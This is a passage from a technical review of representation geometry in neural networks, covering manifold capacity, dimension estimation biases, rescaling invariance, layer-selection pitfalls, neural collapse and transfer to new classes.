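The entries of t are independent standard normal variables, and y is a random set of labels. Each sᵢ is a point in the convex hull of class i, and the cone contains every non-negative combination of the signed points. The anchor points are the points that make the projection longest.

Cover's result is a special case. If each class is a single point and the points lie in perpendicular directions, the projection keeps only the positive components of t along those P directions. Each direction contributes ½ on average, so N_crit is P/2 and the capacity is 2.

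A support vector machine finds the best boundary in the full space. GLUE averages over many random projections and labellings, so its anchor points show which parts of a class typically limit separation. In their later work on transfer to new classes, Chou and colleagues split N_crit into three factors:

N_crit = P × D_eff / [Ψ_eff × (1 + R_eff^−2)]

To calculate them, one writes each anchor point as the sum of its class's centre (the average of the class's anchor points) and a deviation from that centre.

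- **Effective dimension, D_eff,** counts the directions in which the deviations vary. It falls if different classes vary in similar directions.
- **Effective radius, R_eff,** is the size of the deviations relative to the centres. It falls if the centres move apart.
- **Effective utility, Ψ_eff,** lies between 0 and 1 and is low if the classes are more compact than separation requires. It has nothing to do with the Ψ of the 2019 study, which is an average rank correlation.

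For randomly placed spheres, D_eff and R_eff equal the ordinary dimension and radius.

The formula is exact because of how the factors are defined. Let a be the average squared length of t projected onto the anchor points, and b the same for the deviations alone. Let c be like b, but with the length of the centres also counted when normalising, which makes it smaller. The definitions are D_eff = b/P, R_eff² = c/(b − c) and Ψ_eff = c/a. Substituting them into the formula gives N_crit = a. The formula therefore explains why one set of clouds is easier to separate than another, but no experiment could refute it.

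For two classes with D_eff = 10, R_eff = 1 and Ψ_eff = 0.95, N_crit is 20/(0.95 × 2), or about 10.5. The table changes one factor at a time.

| Change | N_crit | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5 | 0.19 |
| D_eff = 5 | 5.3 | 0.38 |
| D_eff = 20 | 21.1 | 0.10 |
| R_eff = 0.5 | 4.2 | 0.48 |
| R_eff = 2 | 16.8 | 0.12 |
| Ψ_eff = 0.90 | 11.1 | 0.18 |
| Ψ_eff = 0.50 | 20.0 | 0.10 |

N_crit is proportional to D_eff. The effect of R_eff levels off for large clouds, because 1 + R_eff^−2 cannot fall below 1.

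In practice the factors do not change independently. The small ball with R = 0.1 and D = 10 has a capacity of 1.25, but D_eff and R_eff alone would give 10.1, so Ψ_eff must be about 0.12. As classes shrink towards points, R_eff^−2 grows without limit but the capacity cannot exceed about 2, so Ψ_eff falls towards zero. Chou and colleagues therefore interpret a low Ψ_eff as a sign of excessive compression.

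The study lists values for 28 networks pretrained on ImageNet, calculated from pairs of classes with 50 images each. D_eff ranged from 6.5 to 13.1, but Ψ_eff only from 0.89 to 0.96. Differences in D_eff therefore affected N_crit much more than differences in Ψ_eff did, although the study uses both to predict how well a network will transfer to new classes.

### Capacity across layers

Cohen and colleagues applied the earlier version of the theory to AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNets trained on ImageNet. At each layer they sampled 4,096 units and measured the clouds of 50 classes. In one version of the experiment, each cloud held the 10% of a class's images that a trained AlexNet recognised most confidently. In another, it held all the class's images, roughly 1,000. The images probably came from the training set, because ImageNet's validation set has only 50 per class.

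Capacity rose from layer to layer, with most of the increase near the end. For the images AlexNet recognised confidently, the dimension fell from over 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the final feature layer, and the radius shrank from more than 1.4 in the pixels to 0.8. With these rounded figures, the simple formula gives a capacity of about 0.019 at the start and 0.13 at the end, a roughly sevenfold increase. The fall in dimension accounts for a factor of 4 and the fall in radius for a factor of about 1.7. Cohen and colleagues recalculated the capacity with either dimension or radius held at its pixel value, and also concluded that dimension matters more.

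Two comparisons show that training produced most of the change. In an untrained AlexNet, capacity hardly improved from layer to layer. When the researchers shuffled images between classes in the trained network, capacity stayed constant across layers, at about the capacity measured for the real classes in the pixels. So photographs of one class are almost as hard to separate from other classes at the input as random groups of photographs are.

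Individual operations in a network often improve one geometric property while worsening another. ReLU units usually reduced the radius and the correlations between class centres but increased the dimension. Max pooling, which keeps the largest activation in each small region, reduced the radius and dimension but usually increased the correlations. Only sequences of trained layers improved the geometry consistently. Dimension also rose in some intermediate layers before falling, and Ansuini and colleagues found a similar pattern using a different definition of dimension.

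Cohen and colleagues also changed the clouds directly. Enlarging each cloud around its centre reduced capacity, and making the centres point in random directions increased it, especially in the early layers. When they replaced the clouds with balls of the same radius and dimension, capacity stayed nearly the same. These interventions are good evidence that radius and dimension determine separability, but they do not test whether either affects errors on new images.

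VGG-16 had a higher capacity than AlexNet in its last layers, and the ResNets had a higher capacity than VGG-16, in line with their accuracy on ImageNet. But as in the early work on intrinsic dimension, there are only a few networks, and they differ in many ways besides their geometry.

### Lazy and rich learning

A network can reach high accuracy without changing its internal representations much. In lazy learning, the weights of the hidden layers stay close to their random starting values, and the network fits the data by slightly adjusting features it already has. In rich learning, the hidden layers develop new features suited to the task. Chou and colleagues (2025) tested whether capacity can be used to distinguish the two. They trained VGG-11 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and small two-layer networks on artificial clouds of data points, controlling the richness of learning with a factor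 that scales the network's output.

Capacity increased more during richer training. In the two-layer networks, it also distinguished the settings better than older measures, such as the change in the weights or the alignment between representations and labels. When the initial features varied in usefulness, capacity ranked the networks correctly, but that alignment did not.

Different geometries can give the same capacity, so measuring radius and dimension reveals differences that capacity alone would hide. As training of the two-layer networks became richer, radius and dimension both fell at first, but in the richest settings radius grew again while dimension kept falling. Recurrent networks trained on simple decision tasks ended with about the same capacity whatever the structure of their initial weights, but some had a large radius and a small dimension and others the reverse.

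The study also includes a theorem linking capacity to accuracy in a two-layer network with fixed random output weights, after one step of gradient descent on the hidden weights. In the limit where the input dimension, the number of hidden units and the number of training examples all grow towards infinity at the same rate, capacity rises with the learning rate, and accuracy rises with capacity.

The connection between capacity and accuracy is real but narrow. Only the learning rate varies, and any two quantities that rise with it are increasing functions of each other. The function relating capacity to accuracy also depends on the ratios between input dimension, width and sample size, so higher capacity need not mean higher accuracy when two networks differ in width or amount of training data.

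### From separability to errors on new images

Capacity describes only the sampled points. A network could send all training images of a class to a single point and every other image to the point of a randomly chosen class. Its training images would then have the highest possible capacity, but it would classify new images no better than chance. Real networks can partly approach this when they memorise. Stephenson and colleagues found that groups of images sharing a random label had shrunk in ways that, according to the theory, make them easier to separate.

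Measuring capacity on new images avoids this problem, and Chou and colleagues used test images throughout their 2025 study. But capacity measured this way partly reflects test accuracy, as does collapse measured on new images.

Cohen and colleagues did not test generalisation, though they expected layers with a smaller radius and dimension to generalise better. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, accept that capacity does not directly predict test accuracy and suggest using the margin instead. If the number of classes per dimension, α, is below capacity, the widest achievable margin is about

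κ = √[(1 + R²)/α] − R√D

With R = 1 and D = 10, the simple formula gives a capacity of α = 0.2, where the margin is zero. At α = 0.1, the margin is 1.3. In pretrained ResNets, the margin at a fixed α grew about sevenfold from the pixels to the last feature layer. A wider margin is a reason to expect fewer errors on new images, but this relies on the general association between wide margins and good generalisation, which was inconsistent across layers and data sets in the competition networks.

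A more direct calculation appears in a doctoral thesis by Chung (2017), *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds*. It estimates the share of a cloud that lies on the wrong side of a given boundary. If h is the distance from the cloud's centre to the boundary, the error is approximately

ε = [H(h/R) − H(√D)] / [1 − 2H(√D)]

H(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The error is about 2.2% for D = 10 and a boundary two radii from the centre, and 50% if the boundary passes through the centre.

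Chung tested the approximation on randomly placed ellipsoids, training a linear classifier on m points from each ellipsoid and measuring its error on 1,000 new points from each. The predictions matched the simulations well. As m increased, the error fell towards zero slightly faster than 1/m if a boundary could separate the complete ellipsoids, and otherwise approached a fixed level above zero.

Ellipsoids are a favourable case because their shape is regular and the points cover them evenly. In general, the error depends on how often new images fall in each part of a cloud, but separability does not. Suppose the far end of the cat cloud extends into the region occupied by dogs. The clouds are inseparable whether 1% or 30% of cat photographs lie there, but the error on cats is 1% in the first case and 30% in the second. A theory of test error must therefore account for how images are distributed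 within each class as well as the outline of the cloud.

Other theories predict errors on new points by assuming a simpler classifier, and in these a high dimension can be an advantage. Li and colleagues consider a classifier that averages m examples of each of two new classes and assigns every further image to the nearer average. If the classes have equal radii and do not vary along the line between their centres, the error is approximately

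ε = H(½ × Δ² × √(mD))

where Δ is the distance between the centres divided by the radius, and D is the participation ratio. With Δ² = 0.5 and one example per class, the error is about 21% for D = 10 and 6% for D = 40. In a cloud with many directions, a single example's deviation from the centre is likely to be almost perpendicular to the deviation of a new image, so it does less harm.

This is consistent with capacity theory, which concerns a different task. Capacity requires a boundary that puts every point of every cloud on the correct side, which each extra direction of variation makes harder, whereas the nearest-average classifier only has to be right for most points. Whether compact, low-dimensional classes are desirable therefore depends partly on what the final classifier must do.

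Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2026), in *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, derived a similar formula for tasks based on underlying variables, such as an object's size or position. For a simple linear classifier trained on p examples, the average error is

E = (1/π) arctan √[π/(2pc²PR) + 1/f + 1/s − 1]

PR is the participation ratio, and c measures how strongly the units respond to the underlying variables. The factor f is high when the network represents different variables in separate directions with equal variance, and s is high when noise lies outside those directions. Dimension appears only in the first term, which vanishes as p grows, so higher dimension helps most when examples are scarce.

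In a network that locates parts of a mouse's body in photographs, the formula's predictions explained almost 99% of the variation in the measured error, though they were slightly biased. This strongly supports the theory, but the tasks divided up body positions rather than object classes, and the comparison was between layers of one network rather than separately trained networks.

All these calculations take the representation as given and estimate how well a linear classifier will perform on it. Like the k-variance bound, they leave out how training adapts the hidden layers to the training images, which affects the generalisation gap. None of these studies tested whether capacity could rank a large collection of trained networks by their generalisation gaps, as the 2019 study did for its measures.

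## How layer, sample size and scaling change the measured geometry

Ranking trained networks by capacity, or by any other geometric measure, requires choosing a layer, a number of images and a way to scale the activations. These choices can change the measured value several-fold without changing any of the network's predictions.

### Participation ratio and the number of images

Suppose a layer has N = 2,048 units whose activations are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. The true participation ratio is 2,048. If one calculates it from M images, the result is about

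measured PR ≈ NM/(N + M)

This is 49 for 50 images and 672 for 1,000. Even 20,000 images give only 1,858.

The shortfall arises because the calculation pairs each image with itself. If the activations have mean 0 and variance 1, the sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the average of (zᵢ · zⱼ)² over all M² pairs of images. The expected value is N for two different images but about N² for each of the M pairs that match an image with itself, so the average is about N + N²/M. The numerator of the participation ratio is about N², and dividing it by this average gives the formula.

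Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derived a more general rule. When all the layer's units are available, as they usually are in an artificial network, it reduces to

1/measured ≈ 1/M + 1/true

The rule is approximate and works best when the dimensions are large and the representations have similar lengths. The table shows the rule applied to single classes from three data sets in the 2020 competition.

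| Images per class | True value 10 | True value 50 | True value 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (Oxford Flowers) | 6.7 | 14.3 | 18.2 |
| 100 (Oxford Pets) | 9.1 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| 5,000 (CIFAR-10) | 10.0 | 49.5 | 192.3 |

When measured from 20 images, a class manifold with a participation ratio of 200 looks much like one with a ratio of 50. If every network sees the same number of images, this bias shrinks the differences between networks but mostly preserves their order. Comparisons between data sets are less reliable because the number of images may differ. A manifold with a true ratio of 200, measured from 20 images, appears to have a lower dimension than one with a true ratio of 50 measured from 100 images. The bias is negligible when the dimension is low and the sample is large, as with Yadav's values of around 10 from 2,000 images.

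Chun and colleagues correct the bias by leaving out, from both the numerator and the denominator, every product in which the same image appears twice. Subtracting the mean introduces products of up to four images, so the method needs at least four images. A small bias remains because a ratio of two unbiased estimates is not unbiased. On noisy artificial data with 50 dimensions, the corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes.

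They also tested the language model Llama 3 on 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected participation ratio was much too low at every layer. It still rose and fell across the layers in roughly the right places, but finer features of the curve disappeared.

### Bias in nearest-neighbour estimates

The two-nearest-neighbour method assumes that points are evenly spread within the distance from each point to its second-nearest neighbour. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) notes that the number of samples needed to satisfy this assumption grows exponentially with the dimension, so it treats its estimates as lower bounds.

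*A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) explains that points near the boundary of a cloud lack neighbours on one side, which is one reason dimension estimates come out too low. In higher dimensions, a larger share of points lies near the boundary. About 10% of the area of a two-dimensional disc is within 5% of the radius from the edge, compared with 92% of the volume of a 50-dimensional ball.

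Schulte and Rügamer found that the underestimate grows drastically with the true dimension, and they argue that it is not consistent across layers. It could therefore distort a ranking more than a constant bias would.

Using more neighbours makes the estimate less noisy but less local. According to *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* (2025), the variance of a related estimator is about d²/(k − 3) for k neighbours. For d = 20, the estimate at a single point has a standard deviation of 10 with 7 neighbours and 4 with 28. The larger neighbourhood includes more of the cloud's curvature and uneven density, which can raise or lower the estimate.

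Noise tends to raise the estimated dimension. In a test on noisy artificial data, Chun and colleagues found that the two-nearest-neighbour method greatly overestimated the dimension. A local version of their corrected participation ratio, calculated within a small ball around each point, recovered the true value.

### Rescaling a hidden unit

Multiplying a ReLU unit's input by 10 multiplies its output by 10. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. If two uncorrelated units each have a variance of 1, rescaling one of them this way changes the variances to 100 and 1. The participation ratio falls from 2 to 101²/(100² + 1²), or about 1.02.

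Other measures change too. In the example of cats and dogs, multiplying the vertical unit by 10 leaves the boundary at z₁ = 6, and every photograph keeps its class. But the Davies–Bouldin index rises from 0.75 to 5.3, and the normalised margin of the cat that was at (5, 5) falls from 0.27 to 0.06. NC1 stays at 0.14 only because the two class means don't differ in the vertical unit.

In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) worked out how far the geometry of a network with one hidden layer can change while its function stays the same. Besides rescaling units, one can duplicate them or add units whose effects on the output cancel. They described the geometry by the inner products between the representations of every pair of inputs, and asked how closely these could match arbitrary target values.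 For P inputs in general position, with P at most one more than the number of values in each input, the correlation between the inner products and the targets can come arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. This takes at most P(P − 1)/2 − 1 hidden units beyond the minimum the function needs, or 1,224 extra units for 50 images. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses the same problem in linear networks.

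### Which measures survive which changes

The activation function determines which transformations of a layer a network can absorb without changing the function it computes. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) shows that ReLU allows only reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number. If the activation function is the identity, any invertible linear map is allowed, including rotations, which a ReLU layer usually cannot absorb.

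Most geometric measures stay the same when the representation is rotated but change when some units are rescaled relative to others. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer's c₃ is a ratio calculated separately for each unit, so rescaling units doesn't affect it, but rotation does.

Geometric stability also depends on how a representation is spread across individual units. To measure it, Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, randomly splits a layer's units into two halves and calculates the cosine distance between every pair of inputs in each half. Stability is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances, averaged over 30 splits. A value near 1 means the two halves give much the same geometry. When Raju rotated one representation to align its axes with its principal components, stability fell from 0.903 to nearly zero, although all distances in the full space stayed the same.

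The table shows which quantities are always unchanged if the later weights compensate for the transformation.

| Quantity | Rotation | Same scaling for all units | Separate scaling of each unit | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance | Yes | No | No | No |
| Participation ratio and effective rank | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Two-nearest-neighbour estimate | Yes | Yes | No | No |
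| True intrinsic dimension | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Davies–Bouldin index | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| NC1, with fewer classes than units | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Hidden margin divided by √ν | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Manifold capacity | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Within-class variation, c₃ | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Geometric stability | No | Yes | No | No |
| Linear separability in the full layer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

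Capacity can change even though separability does not, because its definition involves random projections, and a unit with a very large scale dominates these.

### Does training fix the scales?

In practice, however, nobody trains a network and then multiplies a unit by 10. Training may set the scales systematically, in which case they could carry information. Weight decay is a reason to expect this, because it penalises the sum of squared weights. If a unit's incoming and outgoing weight vectors both have length 1, their squared lengths add up to 2. Multiplying the incoming weights by 10 and dividing the outgoing weights by 10 raises that sum to 100.01, so the penalty is much larger for the rescaled unit.

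Theiss and colleagues proved a general form of this argument. Among networks that compute the same function, those with the smallest sum of squared weights have no unnecessary units, and each feature affects the geometry in proportion to its contribution to the output. Under some further conditions, these networks all have the same geometry, whatever their width.

Real training runs do not all reach that minimum, and studies in this field deliberately vary the settings that determine how close a run gets. The 2019 study included networks with no weight decay. Optimisers also differ, and *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports that Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, produces activations with higher kurtosis than versions of Adam that work in a rotated basis. High kurtosis here means that a few units have far larger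 activations than the rest.

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, trained the same small vision transformer on ImageNet with three optimisers. Muon, the newest, makes updates of equal size in all the main directions of a weight matrix. The effective rank, averaged over 12 layers, was 1.86 with Adam, 3.39 with SGD and 6.88 with Muon. Muon also gave the best accuracy on corrupted images, but Adam came second despite having the lowest rank. Stupariu and Manolache (2026), in *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks*, found a roughly twofold difference between Muon and Adam in the final layer of a network that classifies three-dimensional shapes. The choice of optimiser probably changes the features as well as their scale, so these experiments do not isolate the effect of scale. Still, a difference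 in rank between two networks may mostly reflect which optimisers were used.

Moderate rescaling affects some statistics more than others. In *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (2026), rescaling 32 hidden units by factors between 0.5 and 2 changed a measure of how indirectly the representation moved during training by only 2.4% on average. The participation ratio is more sensitive. If 32 uncorrelated units start with equal variances, doubling the activations of half the units and halving those of the rest reduces the ratio from 32 to 18.

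One remedy is to divide each unit's activations by their standard deviation before measuring the geometry. In the two-unit example, this restores the participation ratio to 2. But a unit that rarely responds then counts as much as one the network relies on. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a similar normalisation for comparing two networks.

### Pooling, centring and width

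A convolutional layer produces a grid of activations for each channel. In ResNet-50, the last convolutional layer has 2,048 channels with 7 × 7 positions each, or 100,352 numbers per image, and averaging over positions reduces this to 2,048. Two photographs of a dog, one with it on the left and one with it on the right, may be far apart before averaging and close together afterwards. Stupariu and Manolache averaged over points at the intermediate layers but used each network's own pooling at the final layer, so part of any change between the last intermediate layer and the final one could come from the pooling.

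Researchers studying language models must similarly choose which tokens to compare. Schulte and Rügamer compared the last tokens of different prompts and found that their average cosine similarity changed little across the layers of Llama. They note that Viswanathan and colleagues compared tokens within the same prompt and found that similarity increased across layers. Schulte and Rügamer also left the last layer out of most of their plots because a final normalisation step drastically alters its representations.

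Small differences in the formula also change the measured geometry. Omitting the mean subtraction lowers the participation ratio of the four cats from 1.47 to 1.09, because the cloud's distance from the origin then counts as variance. Ruan and colleagues calculate effective rank from squared singular values, whereas RankMe uses unsquared ones. For the four cats, after centring, the two versions give 1.65 and 1.89 respectively.

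Layers of different width are hard to compare because the participation ratio cannot exceed the number of units. A rise from a 64-channel layer to a 512-channel one may only reflect this higher limit. Dividing by the width would make a wide layer look more compressed than a narrow one with the same participation ratio. Cohen and colleagues instead sampled the same number of units from each layer. This works best when geometric stability is high, meaning that different samples of units give similar distances. However, among 170 pretrained vision models, Raju found that the DINOv2 models were in the bottom quarter for stability on five of six data sets, despite their strong performance on new tasks.

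### Choosing the best layer afterwards

Researchers who try many combinations of layer, pooling and normalisation and report only the best one can find correlations where none exist. With 20 networks, a measure unrelated to generalisation has a 5% chance of showing a correlation stronger than 0.44 in either direction. If ten layers give independent results, the chance that at least one exceeds 0.44 is 40%. With three kinds of preprocessing at each layer, again assuming independence, it is 79%. Neighbouring layers usually give similar results, so the real chance is lower, but it still grows with the number of combinations tried. The choice of layer can matter a lot. In the 2020 competition, the Davies–Bouldin index was nearly useless at one layer and informative at another.

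*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) analyses the same problem in studies that measure how similar two networks' representations are. These studies often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. For unrelated networks, the expected maximum exceeds the mean by at most a constant times √(log m), where m is the number of comparisons. Deeper networks can therefore look more alike because they have more layers to compare. Greater width also inflates many of the scores when the number of images is fixed.

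Searching across layers for the highest similarity score between two networks can produce a high score by chance. To correct for this, researchers can shuffle the order of one network's images, repeat the whole search, and record the highest score. Repeating this many times shows how high the maximum gets by chance. After this correction, a reported trend for larger models to become more alike largely disappeared for measures of overall geometry, but agreement about which inputs are close neighbours remained.

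The same test for generalisation measures would involve shuffling the generalisation gaps among the networks, searching all the layers again and comparing the best correlation after shuffling with the best one before it. The shuffling should stay within groups of the same architecture, or a measure could pass just because it differs between architectures. Another safeguard is to choose the layer on one collection of networks and test it on another.

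### A fixed protocol

Researchers can avoid most of this by deciding the following before they look at any test errors:

- the layer, and whether to read it before or after the activation function and normalisation
- how to pool over positions or tokens, and whether to centre the activations and rescale each unit
- which images to use, how many per class, and how many units
- the exact estimator, including any bias correction and the number of neighbours
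- the direction of the predicted relationship, and which networks count

Chou and colleagues come close to this in their 2026 study of transfer to new classes. They always used the penultimate layer and a separate point cloud for each class. For each architecture, they varied the optimiser, learning rate, weight decay and random seed, and all the networks had training accuracy above 99%. They point out that earlier work on neural collapse and feature rank mostly compared layers within one network, which does not show that a measure can rank different networks.

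The researchers fixed the layer, but they still compared many measures and singled out those that predicted best, so the strongest correlations in that first experiment may be somewhat inflated. They then tested two of the selected measures, D_eff and Ψ_eff, on a separate collection of networks pretrained on ImageNet.

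## Predicting transfer to new classes

Compact class manifolds should help a network with new images of its training classes, but they may be a disadvantage when the classes are new. Chou and colleagues (2026) compared networks that all classified CIFAR-10 well. Those with less compressed, higher-dimensional class manifolds usually gave better linear probes on other classes. Earlier work had already suggested that compression harms transfer, and some of those experiments changed the compression directly.

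### Variation that only a new task needs

In the earlier cat-and-dog example, the boundary at z₁ = 6 uses only the horizontal unit. Suppose the vertical unit responds to long fur, so that the two cats and two dogs above z₂ = 3 are long-haired. A probe can then separate long-haired from short-haired animals with the line z₂ = 3, even though the network was never trained on those labels. Now suppose training had moved every cat to (3, 3) and every dog to (9, 3). The network would still separate cats from dogs, but long-haired and short-haired cats would be at the same point, so no probe could separate them.

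Partial compression does less harm. If the vertical distances shrink to a tenth of their size, the line z₂ = 3 still works, and a probe can compensate with larger weights. Problems arise if noise in other units does not shrink as well, if there are few labelled examples, or if the probe's training penalises large weights. A tight cluster is therefore a reason to suspect, but not proof, that a network has lost information.

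### Nine training losses on ImageNet

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with nine different losses, using eight networks for each. They measured how tightly the penultimate layer groups the ImageNet classes:

class separation = 1 − (average distance within classes) / (average distance over all pairs of images)

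The distance between two images is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their representations. Class separation is 0 if images of the same class are no closer together than other images, and 1 if each class collapses to a single direction.

The table shows accuracies in per cent. The last three columns are for linear probes on photographs of car models, dishes of food, and breeds of cat and dog.

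| Training loss | Class separation | ImageNet | Cars | Food | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.35 | 77.0 | 60.3 | 74.6 | 92.0 |
| Label smoothing | 0.42 | 77.6 | 54.8 | 72.7 | 92.9 |
| Separate yes-or-no loss for each class | 0.43 | 77.9 | 56.1 | 73.4 | 92.5 |
| Dropout before the final layer | 0.46 | 77.5 | 54.7 | 72.6 | 92.6 |
| Class scores scaled to a fixed length | 0.52 | 77.8 | 45.4 | 66.3 | 92.0 |
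| Extra weight decay in the final layer | 0.57 | 77.7 | 50.3 | 70.6 | 92.4 |
| Penalty on large class scores | 0.60 | 77.7 | 48.3 | 68.1 | 92.3 |
| Cosine similarities as class scores | 0.64 | 77.9 | 36.7 | 62.0 | 91.1 |
| Squared error | 0.85 | 77.2 | 15.3 | 39.8 | 84.7 |

Label smoothing trains the network to give a little probability to the wrong classes. Networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy had the lowest ImageNet accuracy, but linear probes on their features were the best or joint best on seven of the eight new data sets. Across the nine losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average probe accuracy was −0.93. The pattern was much the same with nearest-neighbour classifiers, so the result does not depend on how easily a linear probe can be fitted.

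The losses differ in more than class separation, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied one parameter of a single loss. In the loss that uses cosine similarities, a "temperature" divides the class scores before the network converts them to probabilities. Raising it from 0.04 to 0.08 increased class separation from 0.56 to 0.77 and reduced probe accuracy on cars from 45.1% to 25.7%, even though ImageNet accuracy stayed at 77.6%.

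Greater separation helped when the classes stayed the same. Kornblith and colleagues trained new classifiers for the original 1,000 ImageNet classes on 40,000 images that the networks had not seen, and the networks with more separation did better. They conclude that such networks have overfitted to the training classes, though not to the training images. Class overlap may also explain why slightly more separation tended to help on Pets, since 25 of the 37 breeds in that data set are also ImageNet classes.

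The damage was confined to the last layers, since earlier layers were very similar whatever the loss. Most of the differences disappeared when Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on the new task. For networks trained with squared error, accuracy on cars rose from 15.3% with a probe to 91.4% after fine-tuning, compared with 91.3% for ordinary cross-entropy. Class separation therefore predicts how useful a frozen representation is, but is much less predictive for a network that will be retrained.

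### The tunnel effect

The damage can also start well before the penultimate layer. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes at every layer of image networks. In a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, the probe at the seventh layer already reached 98% of the network's final accuracy. The researchers call the layers up to that point the extractor and the remaining ones the tunnel.

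In the tunnel, accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed, but the representations became much simpler. Their numerical rank fell to about ten, the number of classes. Masarczyk and colleagues computed this rank by counting the singular values of the covariance matrix that exceeded a thousandth of the largest. Probes for ten classes from CIFAR-100 were usually most accurate just before the tunnel, and their accuracy then fell along with the rank.

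Networks trained on more classes had shorter tunnels. In a ResNet-34, the extractor took up 20 of 34 layers on CIFAR-10 and 29 on CIFAR-100. The number of images seemed to matter much less.

In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested how general the tunnel effect is, using 64 networks and 8,604 probes. For each new data set, they divided the probe accuracy at the penultimate layer by the best accuracy at any layer. They counted a network as having practically no tunnel if this ratio was at least 95%, and a strong tunnel if it was below 80%. Of the 64 networks, 39 had strong tunnels and only four had practically none.

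The strength of the tunnel depended on the training data and the architecture. Data augmentation raised the average share of accuracy kept from 64% to 78%, and shortening a VGG-type network from 17 layers to 11 raised it from 69% to 89%. More classes helped a great deal even when the total number of training images stayed at 10,000, and higher image resolution helped too. Every network trained on CIFAR data had a tunnel, but among eight widely used networks pretrained on the full ImageNet, only the two ResNet-50s had one, and theirs were weak.

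These studies mostly compare layers within a network. A layer's position affects more than its rank, so the drop in rank may not be what reduces probe accuracy.

### Training against collapse

Changing the geometry during training is a more direct test. Zhu, Evtimova and colleagues (2023), in *Variance-Covariance Regularization Improves Representation Learning*, added two penalties to the training loss at the output of each block of layers:

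variance penalty = average over units of max(0, 1 − σᵢ)

covariance penalty = average over pairs of different units of Cᵢⱼ²

σᵢ is the standard deviation of unit i, and Cᵢⱼ is the covariance of units i and j. Together, the penalties encourage all units to vary and to carry different information.

Among networks pretrained on ImageNet, average probe accuracy over eight new data sets rose from 62.3% to 68.0% for ResNet-50, but by only about one percentage point for a ConvNeXt and a vision transformer. The car, aircraft and flower data sets accounted for more than four fifths of the ResNet-50 gain.

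Zhu and colleagues tested a case similar to the example of long-haired cats. They trained a ConvNeXt on the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100 and then probed it for the 100 original classes. The penalties raised accuracy from 60.7% to 72.9%, and by between 5 and 10 points on five subsets of ImageNet with the same kind of hierarchy.

To check whether the penalties reduced collapse, they compared the spread of two classes with the distance between their means:

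V = (variance of class 1 + variance of class 2) / (2 × squared distance between the means)

For the cats and dogs, V is (5 + 5)/(2 × 36), or about 0.14. In the ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet, the penalties doubled V from 0.28 to 0.56.

Less collapse may not be the only reason for the gains. The penalties also raised average probe accuracy by 1.1 to 1.5 points in self-supervised networks, which have no class labels to collapse around during training. Units with similar variances and little correlation make a linear probe easier to fit, even if the representation contains no more information.

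*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* describes an intervention that specifically targets collapse. The researchers added a term to the loss that pushes each representation away from its nearest neighbour in the batch. They also replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation, which does not depend on the other images in the batch, and inserted two fixed layers before the classifier. They trained the networks on 100 ImageNet classes and probed them on eight other data sets. The table compares standard and modified networks. A higher NC1 means less collapse, and the error is the probes' average in per cent.

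| Network | NC1, standard | NC1, modified | Error, standard | Error, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 0.77 | 2.18 | 49.5 | 41.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.11 | 1.76 | 49.4 | 47.7 |
| ViT-Tiny | 2.47 | 5.77 | 52.7 | 52.6 |

Collapse weakened in all three networks, but only VGG17 transferred much better. In ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, NC1 more than doubled but the error barely changed. Much of the VGG17 gain seems to have come from the change of normalisation. When the researchers kept batch normalisation and made the other changes, NC1 was 1.40 and the error was 52.0%. That network was less collapsed than the standard VGG17 but transferred worse. Reducing collapse therefore does not reliably improve transfer by itself.

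### Collapse with many training classes

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, argue that collapse can help a network transfer to new classes. Their theory treats each training class as a random draw from a large population of classes. If a network forms tight clusters for many training classes, it should also do so for new classes from the same population, just as a classifier that fits many examples should work on new ones. The difference between training and new classes shrinks as the number of training classes grows, provided the network keeps the class means apart.

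Tight clusters of new classes are easy to learn from a few examples. Suppose a classifier averages n examples of each of k new classes and assigns every other image to the nearest average. Galanti and colleagues show that its expected error is at most

16(k − 1) × V × (1 + 1/n)

where V is the ratio defined above, measured on the new classes. With five classes and five examples of each, V has to be below about 0.013 for this limit to be under 100%. The review *Neural Collapse* (2022) also notes that a bound of this kind can be very large even when the actual transfer error is small.

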